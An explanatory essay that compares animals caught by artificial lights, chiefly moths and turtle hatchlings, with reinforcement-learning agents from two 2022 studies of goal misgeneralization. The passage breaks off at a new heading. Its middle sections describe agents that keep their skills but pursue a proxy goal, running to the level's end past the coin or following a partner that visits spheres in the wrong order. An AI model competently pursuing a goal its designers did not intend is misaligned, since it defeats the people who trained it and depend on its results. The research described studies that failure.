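# Whether Animals Caught by False Cues Pursue a Wrong Goal or Fail to Perceive

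## Evolutionary traps and two ways a learned behaviour can fail

Moths that come near a street lamp often end up circling it, neither feeding nor mating. There are two ways to describe what has gone wrong. The moth may be steering toward the wrong thing, with eyes and wings that work normally but take it to a place that does it no good. Or the light may have disrupted the mechanism that keeps the moth on course, so that it circles without steering toward anything.

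Biologists call the wider class of such mishaps evolutionary traps and have tests for recognising them, but these tests do not show whether an animal is pursuing a wrong goal or failing to perceive. The most precise vocabulary for that distinction comes from machine learning, where two groups of researchers developed it in 2022 to describe programs that behave well in training and badly afterwards.

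### Cues and traps

A cue is a perceptible feature that an animal responds to because it used to accompany something that mattered for survival or reproduction. Animals depend on cues because they usually can't observe what matters directly when they have to choose. For example, an insect-eating bird must choose where to settle in spring, but its chicks' food supply depends on how many insects are there weeks later. The bird can't see those insects yet, so it relies on something it can see, such as fresh green leaves. Robertson and Hutto (2006) give this example in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* and add that the features guiding an animal's choice are usually at least one step removed from the reason natural selection favoured the choice.

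This works as long as the cue and the thing it signals occur together. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, described cases where people suddenly alter an environment and the cue becomes misleading. A response that helped the animal's ancestors now lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing, which is called an evolutionary trap. The older term "ecological trap" covers the special case in which the bad decision is about where to live. An evolutionary trap can involve any decision, including when to migrate, what to eat and whom to mate with.

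Evolutionary traps are usually unintentional. For this reason, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, distinguish them from mimicry and camouflage, in which one animal benefits by giving another false information. A street lamp gains nothing by attracting moths, so the failure must come from how the insect responds, together with the change in its surroundings.

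The machine-learning term for that change is distribution shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a behaviour and those in which it is now used. Robertson and Hutto distinguish three forms the change can take. The cue alone can change, as when a planting scheme fills a poor habitat with the shrubs that a species looks for. The habitat can get worse while the cue stays the same, as when foresters spray a wood and the insects die but the leaves stay green. Or both can change at once, as they would if the spray killed the insects and also made the leaves glisten.

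### What it takes to demonstrate a trap

An animal in a bad place is not yet an animal in a trap. It may have had nowhere better to go, or stronger rivals may have driven it there. Robertson and Hutto therefore ask for three lines of evidence, which they state for habitats:

1. Individuals preferred one habitat to another, or showed an equal preference for both.
2. Some reasonable stand-in for individual fitness (survival, say, or the number of young fledged) differed between the habitats.
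3. Individuals did worse in the habitat they preferred, or liked equally well, than they would have done in another that was available to them.

Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe when animals prefer the worse habitat, because it draws them away from the better one. An equal-preference trap is one in which the animals fail to distinguish the two habitats.

Robertson and Hutto collected 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as showing one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Many of the rest counted the animals or nests in a habitat, but density is poor evidence of preference when dominant individuals can push others out. Five papers met all three criteria, two of them without replication. Even a paper on a seemingly obvious trap, in which young seabirds fly to bright artificial lights and die in collisions with them, fell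 short because it did not measure preference. Robertson and Hutto concluded that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. By 2017, however, Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing wrote that new examples were appearing rapidly.

The first criterion, preference, is awkward for the moth. Robertson and Hutto define preference as the likelihood that an animal chooses an option when others are available, and they say explicitly that the choice need not be conscious. They therefore make no claim about what goes on inside the animal when they use the word. A bird that settles in the sprayed wood may be seeking green leaves for their own sake, or it may be seeking insects and be unable to tell that these leaves hide none. In either case, it shows the same preference and does badly as a result.

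Biologists describe evolutionary traps in language that suggests both readings. They say that an animal in a severe trap "prefers" what harms it, which sounds like a wrong goal, but that an animal in an equal-preference trap is "unable to distinguish" the good option from the bad, which sounds like a failure of perception. A 2019 review, *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, describes animals that apply an old response rule to a new food or predator and go wrong because they put the cue in the wrong category, which also suggests a mistake about what is there. These descriptions were not meant as a theory of the difference, and ecologists mostly don't need one to work out whether a population will decline.

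### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tested this distinction experimentally. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on observations.

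Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. An agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It trained on 100,000 generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few layouts and had to become good at the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, against the end wall.

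The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped gaps and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also tested their agent with the coin made invisible. Its score hardly changed, so the coin had little influence on its behaviour, and the agent probably collected points on the altered levels by bumping into the coin on its way past. In the original experiment, however, the agent missed the coin a little less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

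If the agent was not after the coin, it could have been after the right-hand end of the level or the wall, which are in the same place on ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time. The training method also produces a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, and these estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The same training process had thus replaced the coin with a direction in the component that acts and with a place in the critic.

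Such a substitute is a proxy, something that accompanied the intended objective while the behaviour was taking shape but can later occur without it. Langosco and colleagues hold that this kind of failure requires training varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but not later. They do not think these conditions are sufficient, since an agent might still learn the intended objective, but a proxy is often easier to learn. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably.

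The likeness to a cue is clear. The agent's "goal" was to keep moving right, which is about as simple as a rule of orientation can be. An animal that holds a fixed relation to a light would not need to be any more sophisticated to count as having a goal in this sense.

### The agent with the flipped view

The second kind of failure appears most clearly in an agent that Shah and colleagues tested in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed with each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

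Shah and colleagues then changed the conditions in two ways. In one test they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent went to a spot near the top of the map and stayed stuck there, doing nothing an observer could make sense of. They class this as capability misgeneralization, or capability failure, in which the system stops being competent after a distribution shift. In the other test they left the view alone and replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner, avoiding every obstacle but losing reward at one sphere after another. It could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. They class this as goal misgeneralization.

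The agent was the same in both tests, so the two labels classify encounters between an agent and a particular change rather than agents themselves. CoinRun is another example. In slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues also show a capability failure in that game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can also earn less reward than one with no competence at all. An agent that stands still or wanders at random among the spheres usually finishes with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner ended far below zero.

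### The two definitions

Goal misgeneralization is a failure after a distribution shift in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The two 2022 papers gave the distinction its present form, with definitions and demonstrations, but the idea is a little older. Langosco and colleagues credit 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and others with perhaps the first explicit statement of it, and they took the name from Shah. The papers classify the clear cases the same way, but their definitions differ, and the difference matters a good deal for animals.

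Langosco and colleagues call the reward that training was meant to maximise the intended objective. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in a new setting, it earns little of that reward but appears to pursue some other reward, its behavioural objective. They make this precise by counting an agent as goal-directed if treating it as pursuing a goal predicts its path better than treating it as carrying out a fixed policy.

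Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that did not depend on reinforcement learning. They say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing some task well, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In goal misgeneralization, the behaviour in the new setting must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with another one. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it is not, they call the result a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looks.

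Shah and colleagues count a system as "capable" of a task it has just failed if adjusting it to do the task well would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. For a language model, the adjustment might be a better-worded instruction or a little more training.

They illustrate the idea with a toy program that books flights for a user named Alice. The program scores each flight by multiplying its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night by separate weights and adding the results, then books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In one of the past choices that the program learns from, she took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a night flight with one stop at a cost of 4 and a day flight with one stop at a cost of 8. Her weights give these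 flights −10, −12 and −13, so the flight she chose scores highest. If the program has instead learned weights of 1, −5 and 2, the totals are 9, 1 and 3, and the same flight wins. The heavy penalty for stops determines the result in both cases, so this choice doesn't reveal that two of the program's three weights have the wrong sign. When stops don't determine the ranking in a new list of flights, the program can pick the one that Alice would like least.

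In this program, a quick adjustment means changing the three weights. The program counts as capable of serving Alice because the right weights would make it do so, which means its failure is one of goal. It would not count as capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features records that number and so no setting of the weights would work.

An animal can be in either position. An insect that lays its eggs on water might have an eye that sends the same signal for water and for a shiny surface that kills the eggs. It would fly to the shiny surface and lay its eggs there skilfully. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the outcome is bad and the behaviour looks goal-directed. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what else the insect can sense. If it has another signal that distinguishes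 the two surfaces but gives that signal too little weight, its goal is at fault. If it has no such signal, no adjustment of weights will help, and the failure is one of capability, specifically perception. Such a failure need not produce floundering like the flipped-view agent's, since the insect still lays its eggs skilfully.

The weak point in this second definition is the word "quickly". Shah and colleagues present their account of capability as provisional, and they admit that it is hard to say what counts as quick tuning even for a program with three numbers in it. The 2% result from CoinRun is only indirect evidence of how easily the agent that ran right could be changed after training, because it came from new agents trained from scratch on mixed levels. It shows more directly how small a change in training would have led to different behaviour.

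Neither paper requires the system to contain a goal in any literal sense. Shah and colleagues say that a system can meet their definition without representing a goal internally or searching through possible actions. Langosco and colleagues likewise hold that the failure can occur in a system that has learned no inner process of optimisation. A search-free controller, which maps inputs to actions without comparing possible outcomes, can therefore qualify, so the moth cannot be excluded merely because its behaviour is a reflex. These definitions do not settle whether a reflex can properly have a goal.

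The choice between the descriptions also has practical consequences. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a program that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen and one that scores the results. Better prediction should make the program fail less often through lack of capability. But if the scoring is biased, better prediction may make matters worse, because the program will pursue the wrong goal more competently. Something similar should hold for animals. Keener senses would help an insect that cannot tell a lamp from whatever it normally steers by, but an insect whose goal is to reach lamps would only find them sooner.

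### Three questions for every case

The definitions yield three questions to put to each animal in turn.

CoinRun's designers attached the reward to the coin, so an agent that misses the coin fails by their standard. Nobody specified a reward for the moth, but Robertson and Hutto's second and third criteria provide a working substitute by combining a measure of survival or reproduction with a better option that was open to the animal. These criteria are enough to say that the animal did badly. It is less clear that they are enough to say it missed an *objective*, so the term is provisional here.

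The CoinRun agent still cleared its obstacles, while the agent with the flipped view did nothing coherent. For an animal, one has to ask which abilities still worked at the lamp or on the road, and whether together they reliably led it to a particular result. Vigorous movement alone does not show competence, since a mechanism can run at full power and achieve nothing. Seeing how the animal responds when someone moves or removes the lure can help, much as the permeable wall showed where the CoinRun agent was heading.

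**Could the animal have done the right thing with a small change?** This is the quick-tuning test. The change has to be in the animal, since switching off the lamp would rescue either kind of moth. In a species that learns, a few bad experiences might be enough. Where the response is inherited, the nearest equivalent is a shift in the relative weight the animal gives to signals it can already sense, which is a small change compared with evolving a new sense. Answering the question therefore requires some knowledge of the animal's eyes and nerves, which watching it go wrong will not always provide.

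## The moth at the lamp

People were trapping insects with light by around 1 AD, and have since proposed at least five explanations of why it works. In some, the insect flies skilfully to the wrong place, while in others it loses an ability it normally has.

One explanation is that the moth is trying to escape. An insect among dense leaves can reach open air by flying towards the brightest patch, which is usually a gap in the foliage. A lamp outshines any gap, so the insect flies to the lamp. If this were correct, the moth would closely resemble the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It would fly well and reliably reach a bright spot, but bright spots would no longer lead to open air. The comparison would also hold if insects flew to lamps for their heat.

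The most popular explanation is that the insect steers by the lamp as it would by the moon. An insect can fly in a straight line by keeping the moon at a fixed angle, say 60 degrees to the left of its heading, because the moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as the insect moves. The direction of a lamp two metres away changes constantly, so an insect that keeps the lamp 60 degrees to its left has to keep turning left, and it spirals inwards. This explanation would not settle whether the insect pursues a wrong goal or fails to perceive. The insect would be holding its angle perfectly, but to the wrong object, and it would have lost the ability to fly straight.

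If the lamp blinds the insect, that would be a plain capability failure. On this view, the light overwhelms eyes that have adapted to the dark, and the insect flies erratically or crashes because it can't see.

The fifth explanation is that the lamp disturbs the insect's sense of which way is up. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024). They filmed insects around lamps in three dimensions and concluded that this explanation fits best. It is also the hardest of the five to classify.

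### How an insect finds "up"

A flying insect can't reliably feel which way is down, as a person standing still can, because its manoeuvres produce accelerations that feel the same as gravity, as Fabian explained in Physics World's *Researchers solve mystery of why flying insects gather at artificial light*. Most of its other balance senses detect how fast its body is rotating, not whether it is upright. Large insects such as dragonflies and butterflies have shapes that tend to keep them upright as they glide. Small insects such as flies can't glide, so they must keep correcting their posture.

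The sky is brighter than the ground even at night, especially in ultraviolet and blue light, so an insect that keeps its back towards the brightest part of its visual field will normally be upright. Most flying insects have some form of this reflex, which is called the dorsal light response ("dorsal" means "of the back"). The cue is brightness, which used to indicate which way was up. In Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night*, Fabian said that insects have been flying for 370 million years and that things have gone badly wrong for them only in the last 150 years.

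The reflex also affects where an insect goes, because its flapping wings produce a force in a roughly constant direction relative to its body, partly forwards and partly towards its back. When the insect is level, the part directed towards its back holds it up. When it leans to the left, some of that force pulls it left and it turns, much as an aircraft does when it banks.

What happens near a lamp depends on where the lamp is:

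- If the lamp is to one side, the insect leans towards it and turns towards it. The lamp is still on the same side after the turn, so the insect goes on leaning and turning, and it orbits.
- If the insect has flown past the lamp, it tips its nose up to turn its back to the light behind it. It climbs steeply, loses speed and stalls.
- If the lamp is underneath, turning its back to the light means turning upside down. The force that normally holds the insect up now drives it into the ground.

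Leaning towards the lamp curves the insect's path around it, so the insect stays close without having to aim at the lamp.

### What the cameras recorded

Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with two high-speed cameras, under infrared light they assumed the insects could not see. They collected 477 recordings, with a median length of 1.7 seconds, and noted whether each contained an orbit, a stall or an inversion. Insects from ten orders did at least one of these near a lamp. The 41 recordings made without a lamp contained three stalls and no orbits or inversions.

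The most telling comparison used white sheets. The researchers first shone an ultraviolet lamp down onto a sheet on the forest floor, so that the light reached the insects from below. Insects turned upside down in 42 of 46 recordings. The researchers then stretched a sheet overhead and lit it from beneath, so that the light came from above. The insects flew along under the sheet without gathering at the lamp, and they turned upside down in only two of 55 recordings. The researchers classified the turns by eye and acknowledge that this is somewhat subjective, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

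They also reconstructed flight paths and compared 56 near a point source with 56 under the lit ceiling. A path's tortuosity is its length divided by the distance between its ends, so a straight line has a tortuosity of 1. The median was 3.21 near the point source and 1.21 under the ceiling. Near the point source, the insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp and turned towards it more often than away.

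In the laboratory, the researchers measured how each insect leaned as it flew, which ordinary video does not measure. They glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to the insect's thorax and let the insect fly around a lamp in a tent two metres across, surrounded by eight infrared cameras. They tested two kinds of dragonfly, the common darter and the migrant hawker, and two kinds of moth, yellow underwings and Lorquin's atlas moth.

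They used the markers to calculate an index of how closely the insect's lean matched the direction of the lamp, seen from above. The index is 1 if the insect leans straight towards the lamp and −1 if it leans straight away. It was 0.84 for the darter and about 0.8 for the other three. With the light off, the darter's index fell to 0.17. The insects also leaned much further than usual. The median sideways tilt of a yellow underwing was 48 degrees near a point source and 14 degrees under a diffuse ceiling of light.

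These averages cover thousands of video frames but few animals. There were only two hawkers and three atlas moths, and most of the usable flight took place within half a metre of the lamp.

The researchers also tested insects too small to carry markers, putting flies, honeybees, small moths, mayflies and others in a clear box 20 centimetres across. All of them flew up steadily when ultraviolet light came from above. When it came from below, every kind except fruit flies (*Drosophila*) tipped over soon after take-off and crashed.

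### How the other explanations fare

The flight paths near the lamp are strong evidence against the idea that insects mistake the light for a gap to escape through. An insect heading for a gap should fly towards it, but most of these insects flew across the line to the lamp. Heat is also an unlikely explanation, since LEDs give off almost no infrared radiation and still trap insects in great numbers. Blinding might explain crashes, but it would not explain why the insects kept their backs so consistently to the light.

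To test the moon-compass theory, Fabian and colleagues hung two lamps outdoors, waited until an insect was orbiting one, and then switched that lamp off and the other on. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep the new light on the same side of its body as the old one. In 37 of 70 recordings the insect went on to orbit the second lamp, and in 25 of those 37 it reversed direction, which put the light on its other side. Most of the 37 were day-flying butterflies, which the theory was never meant to cover, but nine of the twelve owlet moths, which mostly fly at night, reversed too. A faulty compass also would not explain why insects turn upside down.

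The researchers also checked whether the dorsal light response was enough to trap an insect. They simulated one whose wings push in a fixed direction relative to its body and whose body turns under three influences:

- Its back turns towards the lamp at a rate *k*₁*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two.
- Its back turns towards true vertical at a rate *k*₂*γ*, where *γ* is the angle between its back and the vertical. This stands for everything else that helps keep an insect upright.
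- Its nose turns towards its direction of travel at a rate *k*₃*β*, where *β* is the angle between them.

The fourth free parameter is the insect's terminal velocity, its top speed in free fall, which sets how strongly the air slows it.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ weight two competing cues for "up". Suppose the lamp is level with the insect, 90 degrees from vertical. If the weights are equal, the cues balance when the insect leans 45 degrees. With the values the researchers used to reproduce an orbit, *k*₁ = 15 and *k*₂ = 1, they balance at about 84 degrees. At that angle the wings hardly hold the insect up, so it would sink, which would put the lamp higher in its view and reduce the lean.

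With these settings, the simulated insect orbited, stalled or inverted depending only on where it started. The researchers then ran 300 simulations of five seconds each with random starting positions and random settings. With the pull towards the lamp switched on, the typical distance to the lamp did not change significantly over the last three seconds. With it switched off, the insects moved away at a median of 1.85 metres per second. The dorsal light response is therefore sufficient to hold an insect at a lamp, although a simulation can't show that nothing else contributes. (The researchers simulated a faulty moon compass too, but the sign of the figure they report contradicts their description of the result. The switching trials are better evidence on that point.)

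### Responses that the reflex does not explain

No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several other experiments bear on how much the reflex explains.

The closest follow-up is a 2026 preprint, *Effects of artificial light colour, intensity, structure and contrast on moth flight*. Briolat, Galloway and colleagues exposed more than 1,200 wild-caught moths of 62 species to LED lamps and tracked over 500 flights in three dimensions. Paths were more tortuous near one lamp than near three lamps giving the same total illumination, and brighter surroundings made them less tortuous. This would be expected if a single bright point gives an insect a false "up". It would also fit blinding, since one strong lamp produces more glare than three weak ones.

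Briolat and colleagues also found that moths caught in light traps were more likely to fly to the lamp than moths caught with nets. This matters for Fabian and colleagues' field recordings, which show insects that had already come close to a lamp. The recordings are good evidence of what happens to such insects, but not of how many others flew by unaffected.

Some moths seem to head for the light. In indoor tests of a tussock moth, *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) reports that 33.3% of males flew directly towards the lamp, compared with 0.6% of females that were not laying eggs. A reflex for staying upright should affect both sexes whenever they fly, so this large difference suggests that activity or motivation also plays a part.

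Another sign of attraction comes from an experiment in which most moths didn't fly. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, put wax moths one at a time into a dark box with a lamp at one end. Only 26% flew during a trial, and none flew straight to the light, but the moths walked on the lamp more often the brighter it was. A reflex that steers by tilting a flying body can't explain this walking. The moths were shop-bought and the box was less than a metre long, so they may not have behaved as wild moths do.

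Blinding remains a possible explanation when the light is sudden. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 386 wild moths to a ten-second pulse of light, roughly imitating a passing car, and released another 42 in the dark. In the dark, 86% flew straight up. After a pulse, only 37% did, and many of the others zigzagged or flew into the lamp. Fabusova and colleagues think a moth might first turn its back to the light and then lose control as its eyes fail. But the erratic flight often began almost at once, without any approach to the lamp, which they say may not fit this explanation. They could not determine the mechanism from their observations.

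Many moths do not fly at all when a light is on. *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths* describes a test of 843 moths of 23 species in which white LEDs at 10 lux cut activity by 85% on average. One explanation Fabusova and colleagues consider for such inactivity is that bright light triggers a daytime response. If so, the cue is again brightness, but the moth is wrong about the time of day rather than about which way is up.

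### Farther from the lamp

Fabian and colleagues studied insects within a few metres of a light, so their results don't explain how the insects got there. In the only experiment they knew of that had tracked moths to a lamp over a long distance, just two of 50 moths released 85 metres away ended their flight at the lamp. They suggest that lamps may mostly trap passing insects.

Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, tested this with a radar that can follow individual moths far beyond the lit area. They expected most of the moths to fly to a streetlight, but only 4% did. The lights still affected many of the others. Both hawkmoths and lappet moths flew more winding paths, and the streetlights acted as a barrier to lappet moths when the moon was not available as a cue.

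Unlike the close-range experiments, that last result suggests that the moon matters. If streetlights block lappet moths only when there is no moon, the moths may use the moon to keep a heading and lose that heading when a lamp is the most prominent light. Degen told the University of Würzburg that her group does not yet understand the interaction precisely. Fabian and colleagues also accept that artificial light may interfere with an insect's compass at longer range, so their evidence against the moon compass applies only near the lamp.

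Estimates of the distance at which a lamp attracts insects vary a good deal. *Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* cites a radius of over 20 metres for moths and over 40 metres for mayflies and caddisflies. Neither figure conflicts with the release at 85 metres. *The rising moon promotes mate finding in moths*, a study of males flying to traps, found no sign that distant artificial lights attracted them. Light can still affect a moth's direction without drawing it to a lamp. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the glow over lit areas affects the fall armyworm in this way.

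A moth's trouble with artificial light may therefore have two stages. Far from the lamp, the moth may lose its heading, which would be a capability failure. Close to the lamp, the dorsal light response takes over, and this behavior is harder to classify.

### A working reflex or a false "up"

If the moth is pursuing a wrong goal at close range, the goal is probably not to reach the light, because a robot built to do that behaves differently. *First Experimental Demonstration of Natural Hovering Extremum Seeking* (2025) describes a flapping robot, which its makers offer as a model of how moths seek light. Its objective is to maximize the reading from a light sensor on its top, and it climbs until the reading peaks, then hovers there. Most of Fabian and colleagues' insects circled, stalled or crashed instead, and Sondhi told Scientific American that the problem is "not a light attraction issue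 but an orientation issue". The orientation explanation also makes it hard to say that the moth *prefers* the lamp, as Robertson and Hutto's first criterion for a trap requires, since a posture reflex can keep an insect near a lamp whether or not it prefers to be there.

The insect's behavior better fits a more modest goal, keeping its back to the brightest region. Its lean closely follows the lamp's direction, and when the researchers switch to another lamp, it can adjust and begin a new orbit. It keeps its back to the light even when this makes it crash. On this reading, the reflex is working properly, and the insect's behavior at the lamp shows what the reflex's goal was all along.

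Alternatively, the insect may be trying to stay upright but be wrong about which way is up. Fabian and colleagues take this view, attributing the trapping to a disrupted "perception of vertical". The moth would then be like the agent whose view Shah and colleagues turned upside down. The comparison is almost literal when a lit sheet is on the ground, because the brightness that is normally above the insect is now below it. But that agent floundered, whereas a moth over a lit sheet behaves so regularly that four numbers are enough to simulate it.

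The return of normal flight under a sky-like ceiling is consistent with both a wrong goal and a failure of perception. Undoing a distribution shift restores good results whatever went wrong. The CoinRun agent, for instance, also succeeds again when the coin is back at the end wall. The overhead sheet therefore shows only that the direction of the light matters.

The inversions are better evidence. An upside-down insect keeps beating its wings, and the force that would hold it up if it were level drives it downwards. This makes sense if the insect is trying to stay in the air but is wrong about which way is up. If it only wanted light on its back, it could get that without flying into the ground. Fabian and colleagues also saw insects right themselves once they were below the lamp, climb above it and turn over again, as if they had recovered and then been misled by the same cue.

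The moon is also a problem for the goal reading. An animal that simply kept its back to the brightest region would lean towards a low moon, or towards the bright horizon at dawn. Insects do not seem to do this, and Fabian and colleagues say that nobody understands why. Perhaps their eyes adapt to a bright patch and discount it, or perhaps the ocelli, small simple eyes that help control the response in some species, affect it only at certain light levels. Either way, "keep the brightest region behind you" describes what insects do at lamps but wrongly predicts what they do outdoors on a moonlit night, and a goal attributed to an animal should fit its behaviour in both places.

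Taken together, this evidence favours failed perception at close range: the insect controls its posture well, but on the basis of a false "up".

The two definitions from machine learning support that verdict less clearly. The moth is a case of goal misgeneralization under a loose reading of Langosco and colleagues' definition. But their stricter test requires that a goal predict the moth's path better than a fixed policy does. The simulated insect is itself a fixed policy that turns at a rate determined by a few angles. Saying that it "wants" its back to the light predicts the same turns, so by this test the moth has no behavioural objective, right or wrong. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the insect could fly normally beside a lamp after a small adjustment.

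### Whether a small change would free the moth

In the simulation, the adjustment only requires setting *k*₁ to zero. The insect is then left with only its other pull towards vertical, and it flies away from the lamp. But the programmers gave the simulated insect the true vertical direction, and a real insect would need some other way to sense it.

Real insects seem to have other sources of information, at least some of the time. Darters flying in complete darkness kept their bodies partly upright. The flies that crashed above an ultraviolet lamp did not tip over above a white one, even though its light also came from below, so something else must have kept them level. In slow flight, an insect could tell which way is down from the pull of its hanging legs. Engineers have shown with robots that this direction can also be worked out from the flow of images across the eye, combined with a measure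 of rotation. Fabian told Scientific American that insects probably use several conflicting cues and that light "overrules and dominates" the others.

The oleander hawkmoth's response to lamps may vary. In the laboratory, three of these moths flew level over the lamps, and their lean hardly followed the light, with an index of 0.24. Yet lamps in the field readily trap this species, and other researchers have seen mature hawkmoths feed while ignoring bright lights. Fabian and colleagues think that a hawkmoth may be able to suppress the dorsal light response in some states, though three animals are too few to establish this. If hawkmoths can suppress it, they are able to fly safely past a lamp but don't always do so.

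By Shah and colleagues' test, an insect like this is capable of normal flight near a lamp. Its failure would then not be a capability failure, and would be a goal failure if keeping its back to the light counts as a goal. This is an odd result for an animal that is apparently mistaken about which way is up. In the program that books Alice's flights, a weight represents how much she cares about cost or stops, while in the moth it represents how much a region's brightness counts as evidence that the region is the sky. Changing either weight is a small repair, so a test based on the size of the repair can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong estimate.

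Evolution also shows how easily the response changes. *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (Altermatt and Ebert, 2016) compared spindle ermine moths from cities that had been brightly lit for decades with others from places where the sky was still dark. The researchers collected larvae from ten populations in France and Switzerland, raised them under uniform conditions and tested over 1,000 adults (Faunalytics, *Light Pollution And Moth Behavior*). The city moths were significantly less likely to fly to light. The researchers think the difference is genetic because they had collected the moths as young caterpillars (*Light exposed moths can't find the flame*), and a University of Basel release attributes it to natural selection.

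This may be the small inherited change that would free a moth from lamps, depending on what changed. Altermatt and Ebert measured how often moths flew to a light, not how they held their bodies beside it, and they expected the change to come with reduced mobility. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues later found in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* that the moths' wings had changed too. If the city moths' eyes or nerves now give less weight to a bright point, evolution has corrected the response. If the moths only fly less, they will reach fewer lamps, but one that comes close may still circle the lamp as its ancestors did.

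## Turtle hatchlings that crawl away from the sea

Turtle hatchlings on a lit beach often get somewhere, whereas a moth beside a lamp does not, which makes it hard to say what the moth is after. Whole groups of hatchlings leave the nest and crawl in fairly straight lines towards a building or a street lamp, and many die of exhaustion or dehydration or are eaten by crabs and birds. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) mentions hatchlings that reached a baseball field during a game, others that burned to death in an abandoned fire, and hundreds that lay dead beneath a single lamp in Florida.

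When hatchlings crawl steadily to a definite place away from the sea, they look as if they are competently pursuing a wrong goal, much like the CoinRun agent running to the end wall. On lit beaches they also crawl in circles, which looks more like a loss of ability. Turtle biologists use a different word for each pattern, although a single mechanism can produce both.

### How hatchlings find the sea

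Sea turtles bury their eggs in the sand above the high-tide line. The hatchlings usually dig themselves out at night and crawl straight to the water, which they have never seen. They do not rely only on an inherited compass direction. The Lohmann Lab, which studies turtle navigation, recounts in *Sea-Finding by Hatchling Sea Turtles* that green turtle hatchlings taken from the east coast of Costa Rica to the west coast crawled west to the sea, a heading that would have led them inland at home.

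Hatchlings find the sea almost entirely by sight. Blindfolded hatchlings circle or stay where they are, and those that can't see the ocean horizon usually fail to head for the sea, even where they should be able to detect it with other senses.

Two visual cues normally point hatchlings toward the sea. On a clear, moonless night, the sea is the brightest direction. It usually also has the lowest horizon, because the beach slopes down to the water while dunes and plants raise the skyline on the landward side.

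Witherington and colleagues model the hatchling as a brightness detector that takes in about 180 degrees of the horizon at once, in a shallow strip. The strip runs from about 10 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above it for loggerheads, but is only a few degrees high for green turtles and olive ridleys. A hatchling could find the brightest direction in this strip by turning until both eyes receive the same amount of light, as *Wavelength Preferences and Brightness Cues in the Water Finding Behaviour of Sea Turtles* proposed. That would be a search-free controller, like the moth's reflex.

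Hatchlings are sometimes more attracted to one light than to another that their eyes respond to more strongly. Red light has to be about 100 times as intense as blue light to produce the same electrical response in a green turtle's retina, but about 600 times as intense to attract hatchlings equally. Hatchlings therefore seem to discount red light that their eyes can detect. One hypothesis is that this keeps them from following the sun or moon, which look yellower and redder near the horizon.

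A lamp behind the beach reverses the brightness cue by making inland the brightest direction. The moon does this much less because it also lights up the sky, water and sand, so no direction is overwhelmingly brighter than the others. A nearby lamp is too weak to light up its surroundings this way, so it stands out against the dark. Witherington and colleagues call it a supernormal stimulus, an object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. Their explanation fits the timing of the 201 cases of hatchlings going the wrong way reported in Florida in 1992. Most happened on nights around the new moon, when there was little moonlight to brighten the rest of the scene.

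### When brightness and horizon disagree

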